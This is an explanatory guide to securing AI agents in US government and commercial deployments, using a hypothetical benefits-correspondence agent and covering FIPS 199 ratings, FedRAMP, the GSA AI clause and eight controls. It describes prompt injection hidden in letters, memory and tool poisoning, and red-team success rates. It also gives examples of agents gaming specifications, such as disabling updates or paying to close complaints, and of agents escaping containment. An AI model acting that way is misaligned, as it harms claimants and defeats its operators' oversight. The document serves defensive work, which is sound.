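# Security requirements for AI agents in government and commercial deployments

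## AI agents, their security risks and how their security is approved

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Security requirements for agents are the protections an organisation demands before it lets an agent act on its behalf, and the proof that those protections work. Government agencies and private companies require much the same protections, but the proof they require and their rules on data and suppliers differ a good deal.

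A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. A federal paper from January 2026 therefore refers to "AI agents" and one from October to "SI agents", but both terms mean the same kind of software.

A hypothetical correspondence agent illustrates the requirements. It runs on a commercial model that the agent's owner accesses through an API (a connection through which one program calls another). It reads 10,000 letters and emails a day, looks up each sender's record, drafts a reply, and sometimes changes an address or releases a payment of up to $500. These figures are assumptions. A US federal benefits agency runs one copy, and a private US health insurer runs another.

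### How an agent works

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone adds software that gives it tools and lets it decide when to use them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this software scaffolding in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

When a letter arrives, the scaffolding assembles a block of text containing the owner's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any notes the system has kept from earlier work (its memory), and the letter itself. The model reads the block and produces a short piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a record lookup for a particular claimant number. The model does not access the database directly. The scaffolding performs the lookup with a credential (a password or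 digital token that the database accepts) and adds the result to the block. The model then reads the longer block and picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final reply.

In an ordinary payment program, a programmer fixes the steps in advance. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's request, points out that an organisation using an agent has to trust the system's judgment as well as its execution. An agent that handles correspondence also reads text from strangers, and it acts with its owner's permissions rather than the sender's. A member of the public who cannot change another claimant's address could therefore write to the agent and try to get it to make the change.

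BSA, a software trade group, raised two further difficulties in comments reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Agents move between tools, which makes a fixed policy hard to enforce, and their behaviour is non-deterministic, so the same letter may lead to different actions on different days. Non-determinism matters a lot for approval because one passed test is only a sample of what the agent might do with that letter.

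### The main risks

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, an attacker might send the benefits agency an ordinary-looking letter about a claim. A passage in the letter, perhaps placed where a human reader would skim, tells the system that the claimant has moved and that it should update the address and release the outstanding amount. The scaffolding pastes the letter into the same block of text as the owner's real instructions. Developers train models to distinguish commands from material to work on, but this training only makes the distinction more likely and doesn't enforce it. If the model takes the passage for an instruction, it calls the address tool and then the payment tool. Both tools accept the calls because the agent's credential is valid, and the log records two permitted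 actions by an authorised agent.

The $500 limit caps each loss but not the number of losses. Assuming that one letter in a thousand carries such a passage and that half of those passages work, the agent would release five fraudulent payments a day, each within the limit, worth up to $2,500 in total.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviewed the responses to NIST's request and found a consensus that prompt injection through outside content was the top threat. Some responses cited adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence, that got past defences against injection and similar tricks more than 90% of the time. That figure does not estimate how often a casual attempt would succeed, but it is reason enough not to rely on the model's refusal as a safeguard. Several respondents, including the AI company Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike,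 wanted at least one deterministic layer outside the model, meaning ordinary code that applies a fixed rule whatever the model outputs. For the correspondence agent, that could be a payment tool that blocks payments to anyone whose address changed in the past 30 days.

An attacker can also poison the data or tools an agent depends on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed persistent memory poisoning and the tool supply chain alongside prompt injection in its response to NIST. A false note in the agent's memory can do damage long after it is planted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a less obvious danger with tools. A model chooses its tools partly by reading their descriptions, and it picks persuasively described tools more often. A compromised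 tool can also send instructions back to the model.

Excessive permissions increase the damage from every other failure. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owner checked its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The correspondence agent needs to read only one sender's record at a time, but if its credential opens the whole database, a single letter that manipulates the agent puts every record at risk.

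AI agents can cause harm without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The six agencies give this as an example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. Similarly, the correspondence agent might find that a $500 payment is the fastest way to close an angry letter.

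In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gave such events an official name. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker prompted, so prompt injection does not count. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. Examples in the document include unauthorised financial transactions. Agents have also escaped their limits in practice. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) treats that year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a containment failure, and criticises both the developers' security practices and the regulation around them.

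The terminology for AI agent security is still changing. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Neither copy of the correspondence agent meets that standard, since both read personal records and move money. The advice is not binding, but whoever approves the agent should expect to explain why they departed from it.

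### Controls, evidence, certification and the decision to accept risk

People often say that an agent "is secure" or "is approved" when they mean one of four things. A security control is a specific safeguard that someone can check. Evidence shows that the control works. A certification or attestation is an outside party's finding about some part of the system. Risk acceptance is the decision to run the agent despite the remaining risk.

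| | At the benefits agency | At the health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The payment tool rejects any amount above $500 | The same |
| Evidence | Results of assessors' attempts to break the limit; payment logs | Much the same tests and logs |
| Third-party finding | Certification of the model's cloud service by FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme | An independent auditor's report on the vendor's controls, such as a SOC 2 report |
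| Risk acceptance | A named official signs an authorization to operate | An executive approves the launch under the company's own policy |

With agents, more than with older software, security controls can be in place without evidence of what the system did. Goli (2026) observes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a security team may know what an agent has permission to do and still be unable to prove what it did. A permissions list would show that the correspondence agent is allowed to change addresses, but only a record linking each change to the letter, the model's output and the tool call would show why it changed a particular one. Agents are also hard to test before launch. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, concedes in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that agents remain challenging to evaluate for vulnerabilities.

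Certification causes a different confusion because it usually covers only part of the agent. A FedRAMP certification may cover the cloud service that hosts the model, but it does not cover the payment tool that the benefits agency wrote or the instructions that its staff gave the model. It also does not by itself permit the agency to use the service. A SOC 2 report has the same limit for the insurer.

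The organization that deploys an AI agent, not the vendor or auditor, accepts the security risk. In a federal agency, a senior official called the authorizing official makes this decision, is accountable for it, and records it in an authorization to operate (ATO). US law creates no general equivalent in private companies. An insurer, for example, assigns the decision through its own policies, typically to the executive who runs the affected business, with the chief information security officer advising and the board overseeing. This less formal process is quicker but can leave no specific person responsible, so an insurer would benefit from recording who is responsible before the agent is deployed.

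### What NIST asked, and what it heard

Serious federal work on standards for agents began with NIST's request for information, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published on 8 January 2026. The request focused on risks from an agent's underlying model rather than flaws that agents share with other software. These risks were attacks through hostile data during training or use, deliberately placed backdoors in models, and harm caused by uncompromised models. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as the correspondence agent, and not ordinary chatbots.

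NIST's questions fell under five headings: threats, security practices, assessment, deployment environments, and a general heading that included research needs and other countries' approaches. Several bear directly on approval, such as what documentation a model's developer should give the firms that build on it, how an owner might undo an agent's unwanted actions, and whether some existing cybersecurity practices are unsuited to agents.

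More than 930 organisations and individuals responded by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though Wallsten and Lam put the number of substantive comments at just over 80. NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), was published in May as NIST AI 800-5. It found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards from government.

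The responses are opinions from people who chose to take part, many of whom sell agents or products that secure them. NIST's opening question also asked for threats "unique" to agents, which invites the answer that such threats exist. The claim that existing practice needs adapting is better supported, because respondents pointed to specific places where that practice fails. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. NIST appears to agree, as its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's incident-response guidelines as future work.

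The most common recommendation was to extend the existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, were among those who wanted NIST to add material on agents to publications such as SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that federal systems must draw on. The six agencies behind the May guidance take the same view, arguing that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. This approach is probably right, because an agency that already assesses access rights, logging and suppliers would gain little from a separate assessment of the same things. Firms that already comply with the existing frameworks also have a self-interested reason to favour it, since they would have the least to change.

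Extending existing frameworks to agents has a weakness, though. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that some failures of an agent system come from the way its parts connect, not from a single bug. In the correspondence agent, the model, the address tool and the payment tool could each pass inspection and still allow fraud when combined. This is a problem with narrow assessments more than with the frameworks themselves, because an assessor can draw the system boundary (the limit of what the assessment covers) to include all three. One response, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Security considerations for artificial intelligence agents*, did ask for something new. It proposed a standard credentialing framework that would reserve the most powerful cyber capabilities for users who are traceable, expert and well controlled. This would matter more to security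 researchers than to an office using an agent to answer letters.

Trade groups mostly wanted any guidance to stay voluntary. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that premature mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. NIST is not a regulator and cannot impose such mandates. But Wallsten and Lam doubt that a NIST standard would stay optional for long, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, procurement rules may incorporate it, and insurance underwriters may adopt it. They also worry that the technical designs NIST favours, such as those for identifying agents, could become a barrier to smaller firms.

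### Proof, data and vendors

If the benefits agency and the insurer eventually use the same NIST guidance, their technical safeguards should be similar. The first difference is in how they must prove that those safeguards are adequate. The agency's authorizing official needs an assessment against the federal catalogue of controls, in the form federal rules prescribe. The insurer has to satisfy its own management, its regulators and its business customers, who usually accept an auditor's report and settle the rest by contract.

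The letters also fall under different rules. Those sent to the agency become government information, and some may count as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the agency to protect. The insurer's letters contain health information, so privacy law applies, as do any promises the insurer has made to its customers.

The insurer is largely free to choose its model vendor. Federal rules narrow the agency's choice, and the agency has to consider from the start how it would replace the model if the vendor became unavailable or unacceptable. An insurer that takes on federal work can find some of these terms in its own contracts, so one agent may have to meet both sets of requirements.

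## Working out which requirements apply to a deployment

Most security rules apply to an agent because of facts about the deployment, such as who owns the data, and not because the software is an agent. Five questions, taken in order, bring out those facts:

1. Whose data does the agent touch?
2. Who operates the agent?
3. Does a vendor sell it as a cloud service, did the agency build it, or does a contractor use it internally?
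4. How sensitive is the data?
5. What harm could the agent's actions do?

Which set of rules applies depends on who owns the data, who operates the system and how it is supplied. The data's sensitivity and the potential harm then determine how demanding those rules are. A team that starts with sensitivity may assess the system against rules that don't apply to it.

### Data, operator and form of supply

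Government information is still subject to federal security requirements when it moves to a nonfederal organization's computers, but the requirements are different. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, explains the difference for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Federal systems protect CUI with controls from SP 800-53, while contractors, universities and state governments that receive it under a federal contract or agreement follow SP 800-171.

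The operator matters because a system that a company runs on an agency's behalf counts as a federal system. A company that the agency pays to answer its mail is probably running one. If a company receives a file of CUI while repairing the agency's mail-sorting machines, it can keep the file on its own nonfederal systems under SP 800-171. If the contract is unclear, the company should ask before building anything, because switching between the two publications late would require a new assessment.

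How an agent is supplied determines who has to show that it meets security requirements. A vendor that sells an agent as a cloud service seeks FedRAMP certification for it. An agency that builds an agent has to document and assess the whole system itself, even though the model inside is usually a cloud service. A contractor mostly decides for itself how to secure its internal tools until government data reaches them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, provides separate contract language for different types of system in its *Security and Privacy Requirements for IT Acquisition Efforts* (2023), including language for contractors' own systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI).

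### When the GSA AI clause applies

GSA also has a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on protecting government data in language-model systems. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause lists agentic systems among these products, alongside chatbots, generative assistants and document tools that contain a language model. An email program that drafts whole replies would probably qualify. It is less clear whether one that only suggests subject lines would, because "material" is open to interpretation.

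The clause is "self-deleting", meaning it can appear in a contract but have no effect. Wiley's lawyers say this can happen if the contractor uses the language model only on its internal systems, or if the product includes a language model that the contract doesn't require, the government doesn't access and nobody uses to process government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, adds that the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, can bring internal tools back within the clause.

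A contractor can safely assume the clause does not apply if it uses an agent only internally and with no government data. If an internal agent reads government data, the contractor may still be able to argue that the clause does not apply, but relying on that argument without asking the contracting officer would be unwise. Other terms, including those on CUI, would apply to the data anyway.

The main contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data under the contract. A company that supplies a model over an API could therefore be a subcontractor even if it has never dealt with the government.

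The records an agent produces also matter. The clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, individually or together, how the government works. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) traces the idea to a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, proposed in July. At the benefits agency, the log entry for one letter would reveal little, but a year of entries could show the size of the backlog and which claims the agency pays without human review.

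The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. A contract outside GSA's rules may not include the clause, so an agency that buys a model through one needs to read the contract.

### How federal agencies rate a system

Once a system falls under federal rules, the agency rates how much damage a security failure could do. The method comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, or FIPS 199, which is mandatory for federal agencies. It covers three security objectives:

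| Objective | What a loss means | Example from the correspondence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised disclosure of information | A reply contains another claimant's record |
| Integrity | Unauthorised modification or destruction of information | A planted instruction changes a claimant's address |
| Availability | Disruption of access to information or to the system | The model's API fails and letters pile up |

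The agency rates each objective low, moderate or high, based on how badly a loss could affect the organisation, its assets or individuals. Low means a "limited" adverse effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people. Moderate means a "serious" effect, such as significant loss or harm. High means a "severe or catastrophic" effect, such as someone's death.

To reach these ratings, the agency lists every type of information that the system takes in, stores, processes or outputs. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* catalogues information types and gives each a provisional rating. Its entries for payments, customer services, personal identity, entitlement events, and retirement and disability all fit the correspondence agent. The agency adjusts the provisional ratings to its own circumstances. It then rates the system as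 a whole, considering factors such as whether combining the information makes it more sensitive and which other systems are connected. It also records its reasons.

The same types of data can need different confidentiality ratings depending on whom they describe. NIST gives the example of three lists of names, addresses and phone numbers: one of newsletter subscribers, one of people who have filed for retirement benefits, and one of undercover police. A leak of the newsletter list would be a nuisance, while a leak of the undercover list could get someone killed. The benefits agency's records resemble the retirement list. If any of those records are CUI, their confidentiality rating must be at least moderate.

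The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall rating. Under NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)*, this rating determines whether the agency starts from the low, moderate or high baseline. Each baseline is a preselected set of controls from SP 800-53. Moving from low to moderate can be expensive. At GSA, for example, the 2025 edition of *Security and Privacy Requirements for IT Acquisition Efforts* requires an independent security assessment for systems rated moderate or high, and each contract specifies whether the contractor or the government provides it.

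### Why an agent may rate higher than a chatbot

Suppose the benefits agency also runs a chatbot that reads the same claimant records and answers questions about them. Either system could leak a record, so both should have the same confidentiality rating. But the chatbot can't alter a record. If it gives a claimant the wrong payment date, the right date is still in the database and a clerk can find it. The correspondence agent changes records in the database, and other systems act on those changes. If it enters a false address, the claimant's next benefit payment could go to a stranger.

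The $500 payment limit does little to lower the integrity rating, because the agency has to consider the total effect of a failure. If the agent makes 200 address changes a day and a fault corrupts all of them for five days before anyone notices, a thousand people could miss a benefit payment, which is a serious harm to those who live on these payments.

The ability to write records doesn't always change the overall rating. If confidentiality is already moderate, raising integrity from low to moderate leaves the system on the same baseline. The change in integrity matters more for an agent that handles nothing secret, such as one that edits the agency's public web pages. That agent might rate low on confidentiality, but a false page about how to make a claim could direct thousands of people to a fraudster.

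FIPS 199 also fits agents imperfectly, because it rates what could happen to information and systems, and an agent can do harm in other ways. For example, an agent could send a letter that wrongly tells a claimant her benefits have ended, without disclosing information, altering a record or interrupting a service. It therefore makes sense to answer the question about harm separately, by listing the worst result each of the agent's tools could produce.

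### The commercial side

When a private company in the US deploys an agent, its duties depend on its contracts, its sector, and where it and its customers are located. No single rule requires it to review the agent before launch. A business customer may require a SOC 2 report before sharing any data. A health insurer has to follow health-privacy law whatever software it uses, and a company with customers in several states or countries may have to comply with several privacy laws.

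Contracts can also make voluntary guidance binding. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector-Specific Goals* (2026), drawn up with an industry council, sets out voluntary security goals for companies that supply financial institutions. The goals draw on expectations that financial institutions already face under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. A small company that sells an agent to a bank might have no direct duty to meet the goals, but it would have to if the bank wrote them into its supplier contract.

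A company can still work through the same five questions. It will end up with a list of obligations from different sources instead of one rulebook, and someone in the company has to keep that list up to date. Companies can also use the FIPS 199 ratings, which are free and would help an insurer explain to its board why an agent that makes payments needs more testing than a chatbot.

### Six typical outcomes

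| Deployment | Main requirements | Usual route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service sold to a federal civilian agency | SP 800-53 controls at the rated level; the GSA AI clause if it is in the contract | FedRAMP certification, then the agency's ATO |
| Agent built by a federal agency | SP 800-53 controls across the whole system; the GSA AI clause may apply to the purchase of the model | The agency's ATO, with FedRAMP certification for the cloud services underneath |
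| Defence contractor's internal agent | SP 800-171 if the agent handles CUI; other contract terms | Contractor cybersecurity certification where the contract requires it |
| State government agent | State law and policy; SP 800-171 for CUI received under a federal agreement | The state's own process |
| Regulated company's agent | Sector rules, privacy law and customer contracts | Internal sign-off, with evidence for regulators and customers |
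| Unregulated company's agent | Customer contracts; general privacy and consumer law | Internal sign-off |

A deployment can fall into more than one row. A defence contractor that uses an agent internally and also sells it to a civilian agency as a cloud service has to satisfy both sets of requirements.

### Classifying the correspondence agent

In this example, the benefits agency's staff wrote the scaffolding and tools, and the agency bought access to the model through a new GSA contract in November 2026. The letters and claimant records are government information, and some are probably CUI. The agency operates the agent and built most of it, so it needs an ATO for the whole system and FedRAMP certification for the cloud service that supplies the model. The GSA AI clause applies to the model contract because the government is buying a language model that will read government data.

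Reasonable ratings would be moderate for confidentiality and integrity, and low for availability, which makes the system moderate overall. The low availability rating depends on clerks being able to answer letters by hand when the agent is down. If the agency has moved those clerks to other work, a five-day outage would leave 50,000 letters unanswered, and a moderate rating would be easier to defend.

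The insurer runs the same software but has no federal contract, so FIPS 199, FedRAMP and the GSA AI clause don't apply. Its obligations come from health-privacy law, state insurance rules, and its contracts with the employers that buy its plans. The agent could do much the same harm as at the agency because it has the same tools, so the insurer should test the address and payment tools hardest.

Now suppose the insurer wins a contract to answer mail for a federal health programme. The code stays the same, but the insurer now handles government data and runs a system on an agency's behalf, so it needs SP 800-53 controls and an ATO from the agency. It is less clear whether the GSA AI clause applies. The insurer could argue that the government is buying a mail service and that the agent is an internal tool. But the agent would regularly read government data, and the contracting officer might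 well disagree.

### Two common errors

The first error is to leave part of the agent outside the system boundary. A team might omit the model endpoint, the network address to which the scaffolding sends its requests, because the vendor runs it, even though the text of every letter and the claimant's record go there. Tools that belong to another office are also easy to miss. The finance office's payment system may already have its own ATO, but the people who assessed it probably assumed that a trained clerk would start each payment. If the team leaves out both the payment tool and the address tool, the agent appears only to read and write letters, and the team sets its integrity rating too low. To avoid this, the team can follow one letter from arrival to archive and note every place that stores or receives its text, every credential the agent uses, and every system it can change.

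A vendor's certification does not necessarily cover an agent built on the vendor's model, though teams assume it does. Under the GSA AI clause, compliance can depend on how a customer configures and deploys a model. In those cases the contractor has to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains, but the agency still has to choose the right settings.

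The certification may not cover the service through which the agent uses the model. A vendor can offer the same model through a certified government service and an ordinary public API, and if a developer copies the public API's address into the scaffolding, the letters go to the uncertified service. The insurer can make the same mistake with a SOC 2 report. These reports also often list controls that customers must operate themselves. Before approval, someone should check that the certification or report covers the agent's endpoint and the features it uses.

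## Setting up the security controls both environments need

The correspondence agent needs the same eight safeguards at the benefits agency and at the insurer. Most are ordinary cybersecurity measures, adapted to software that chooses its own actions. No training method reliably stops a model from following malicious instructions in a letter, so these controls mainly limit what the agent can do if it follows them.

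### A separate identity for each agent

Each agent needs its own account, with its own identifier and credential, so that other systems can tell it apart from the people it works for. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on identity failures in agent deployments, describes lending agents staff logins as already common. Suppose a clerk lends the correspondence agent her login. The payment system records every payment the agent releases as hers, and nobody can prove afterwards who made a disputed one. The agency also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the clerk's. An agent that runs on an employee's own computer, under that employee's account, causes the same problems.

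The agent's account should have a named human owner. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, goes further by proposing a short-lived identity tied to facts that other systems can verify, such as a digital signature over the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check before each critical operation. If someone altered the agent's code, for example, a payment system would reject its next request. This only partly works for an agent that reaches its model over an API, because the owner can sign the agent's code but must rely on the vendor to say which model is running.

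As evidence, the team can produce an inventory of agents, accounts and owners. An assessor can then pick a few payments and trace each one to an agent and a responsible person.

Older standards already provide much of the technology needed. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity that other programs can verify, and OAuth 2.0 lets a person or organisation delegate limited access without sharing a password. NIST is still working out what to recommend for agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on the subject. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of those comments and a resource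 hub but no project description. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) added design principles on 27 October. Federal teams that need guidance sooner can use ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a practical guide to identity and access management for agents in government.

### Short-lived, narrow permissions

A permission should cover one task and expire when the task ends. When a letter arrives, ordinary code can look up the claimant number and request a token that opens only that claimant's record and expires after ten minutes. If instructions in the letter then cause the model to request another person's record, the database rejects the request.

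This protects every record except the one named in the letter. An attacker who writes in under a victim's name and number gets a token for the victim's record, so the agency needs ordinary fraud checks, such as sending a confirmation to the old address.

Teams often give an agent a permanent API key because it is the fastest way to get a prototype working. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. People also leave keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. Ordinary tokens also work for anyone who presents them. The DPoP protocol reduces this danger by tying a token to a cryptographic key that the rightful holder keeps, so a stolen token is useless without that key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

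Even permissions that expire quickly can be too broad. A token with "write access to claimant records" lets the agent change a bank account number when it only needed to change an address. Newer specifications such as Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify the exact action and record. An agent looking for another way to finish its task may also find and use a forgotten credential from an old account elsewhere in the organisation.

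An assessor can test all this by presenting an expired token, requesting another claimant's record, and trying to change a field outside the token's scope. The database should refuse each request.

### An approved list of tools

The scaffolding should offer the model only tools that the owner has reviewed and reject calls to any others. The list of approved tools should fix each tool's name, version and description. Otherwise, a supplier's update could change a tool's description, and so how often the model picks it, without anyone at the agency noticing.

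A short list of tools can still provide little protection, because a single tool that runs any database query or sends a request to any web address restores nearly all the access the other restrictions removed. The correspondence agent should have a tool that changes one claimant's mailing address and nothing else, and the payment tool's own code should enforce the $500 limit.

The assessor should compare the running configuration with the approved list, then try an unlisted tool, a $501 payment, and several $500 payments in a row to the same person, which teams often forget to test.

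### Isolation of code and network access

If the correspondence agent opens attachments or runs code, it should do so in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a program can read, which other programs it can run and which machines it can contact. The agent's outgoing connections should reach only the model, the claimant database, the payment system and the mail system.

Network limits help most against data theft, because a thief has to get the data out. But this agent's job includes sending letters, so a hostile message could ask it to put someone else's details in a reply, and the firewall would let the reply through as normal mail. A separate check that each reply goes only to the address on file and contains only that person's data would prevent most of these leaks.

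Sandboxes fail when they contain something valuable, such as a credential in a readable file, or when someone opens a connection for debugging and forgets to close it. In October, federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA urged frontier AI developers to harden their sandboxes and stop models from escaping. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The guidance is voluntary and addresses developers rather than benefits offices, but an office can borrow the basic approach of testing from the inside. The assessor runs code where the agent runs it and tries to reach a forbidden address, the host computer's files and the agent's credentials.

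### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted content

This control has the least precedent in older software, because the model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's letter as one text. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions instruction hierarchy and agent designs that use trusted models as two newer approaches. With an instruction hierarchy, the developer trains the model to rank the owner's instructions above anything it finds in a document. This lowers the chance of hijacking, and labels around the letter may lower it a little more.

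A stronger design uses two models. The first has no tools. It reads the letter and fills in a fixed form with the claimant number, the type of request and any new address. Ordinary code checks the form, and a second model, which has tools but never sees the letter, chooses the action. A command hidden in the letter can reach the second model only if the form has a free-text field. A distressed or unusual letter may not fit the form, so clerks would have to handle more mail. An attacker can also still get a false address change recorded on the form by asking for one.

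If the agent saves a note in memory based on a letter, the note is as untrustworthy as the letter, and the scaffolding should label it as untrusted too.

The evidence an assessor can gather depends on the design. For the two-model version, the assessor can inspect the code to confirm that no path carries the letter's text to the second model. For a trained hierarchy, the assessor can only run attack tests, which produce a success rate rather than a pass or fail result.

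### Human approval of consequential actions

An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. Fixed code should determine which actions are held, because a hijacked model won't flag its own actions for review. For the correspondence agent, the obvious actions to hold are address changes and payments to recently changed addresses.

Human approval fails when an agent asks for permission so often that reviewers click "allow" without reading the requests. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief sends one login prompt after another until the account's owner taps "accept" to make them stop. It suggests looking at "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned series of actions at once. This reduces the number of prompts, but a reviewer who misses a problem in the plan has then approved every step.

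The reviewer should also see the original letter and the existing record next to the proposed change. If the screen shows only the agent's summary ("claimant has moved, documents in order"), a hijacked agent can mislead the reviewer. An agent that can ask its reviewers questions might ask for a password, so the scaffolding should block requests for credentials.

The most useful way to test whether reviewers are checking requests is to plant known bad ones in the queue and count how many they catch. Approval times also help, because a clerk who approves 400 address changes in an hour isn't checking them.

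### Complete action logs

A useful log entry contains the letter, the full text the model received, the model's output, the tool call and its result, the credential, the model version and the name of anyone who approved the action. The scaffolding should write entries to storage that the agent can't alter.

Many systems log only the tool calls, which show what the agent did but not why. Complete logs hold a copy of every letter, so the team has to protect them as carefully as the claimant database. They also soon grow too long for anyone to read through, so the owner needs automated searches for unusual patterns, such as several claimants moving to one address. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing such monitors as a separate practice from monitoring itself, which makes sense because a lack of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the monitor is broken.

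To test whether the agent's log is complete, an assessor can check each payment in the payment system's ledger against the log. Every payment should have a log entry with enough detail to reconstruct why the agent made the payment.

### A tested way to stop the agent and undo its work

To stop the agent, the owner should be able to revoke its credentials, block its calls at the payment and address tools, and freeze any actions already in the queue. Teams tend to overlook the queue, and if they switch off only the scaffolding, payments the agent has already requested may still go out. Telling the model to stop does not count as a stop control, since the model may misread the message or carry on.

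Undoing an agent's work takes preparation. The database has to keep the old address after each change. A one-day delay on payments gives staff time to cancel them. The agency can't recall a posted letter, so it needs a correction letter ready and a way to find everyone who should get it.

Whoever shuts the agent down should save its logs and memory first, or at least not wipe them. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting evidence alongside shutdown, then verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents but, according to the document, may also apply to those that deploy them.

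The team tests its response with a timed drill. It gives a test copy of the agent some hostile letters, raises the alarm, and measures how many actions the agent completes before all activity stops and how many records the team can restore.

### What attack tests have measured

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes NIST's first tests, from January 2025, which used AgentDojo, an open test suite from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In each test, the agent encountered data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the more resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office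 tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings.

Repeated attempts also helped the attackers. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded at least once, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. NIST therefore recommends reporting a separate rate for each task. Whoever approves the correspondence agent should want one attack success rate for false payments and another for leaked records.

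*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports newer evidence from a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid it in its final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model.

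At least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign, which its developers had trained specifically to resist injection. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse.

The fall from 81% to 3% doesn't measure how much agents improved, because the first figure is for the best attack a skilled team could write and the second averages every attempt by anyone who entered. Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That reasoning is fair with respect to information, but a skilled attacker would still do better than the average entrant, and someone writing to a benefits office can read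 the reply and try again. The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the score, and an attack on the correspondence agent doesn't need to hide anything if nobody reads the agent's summaries.

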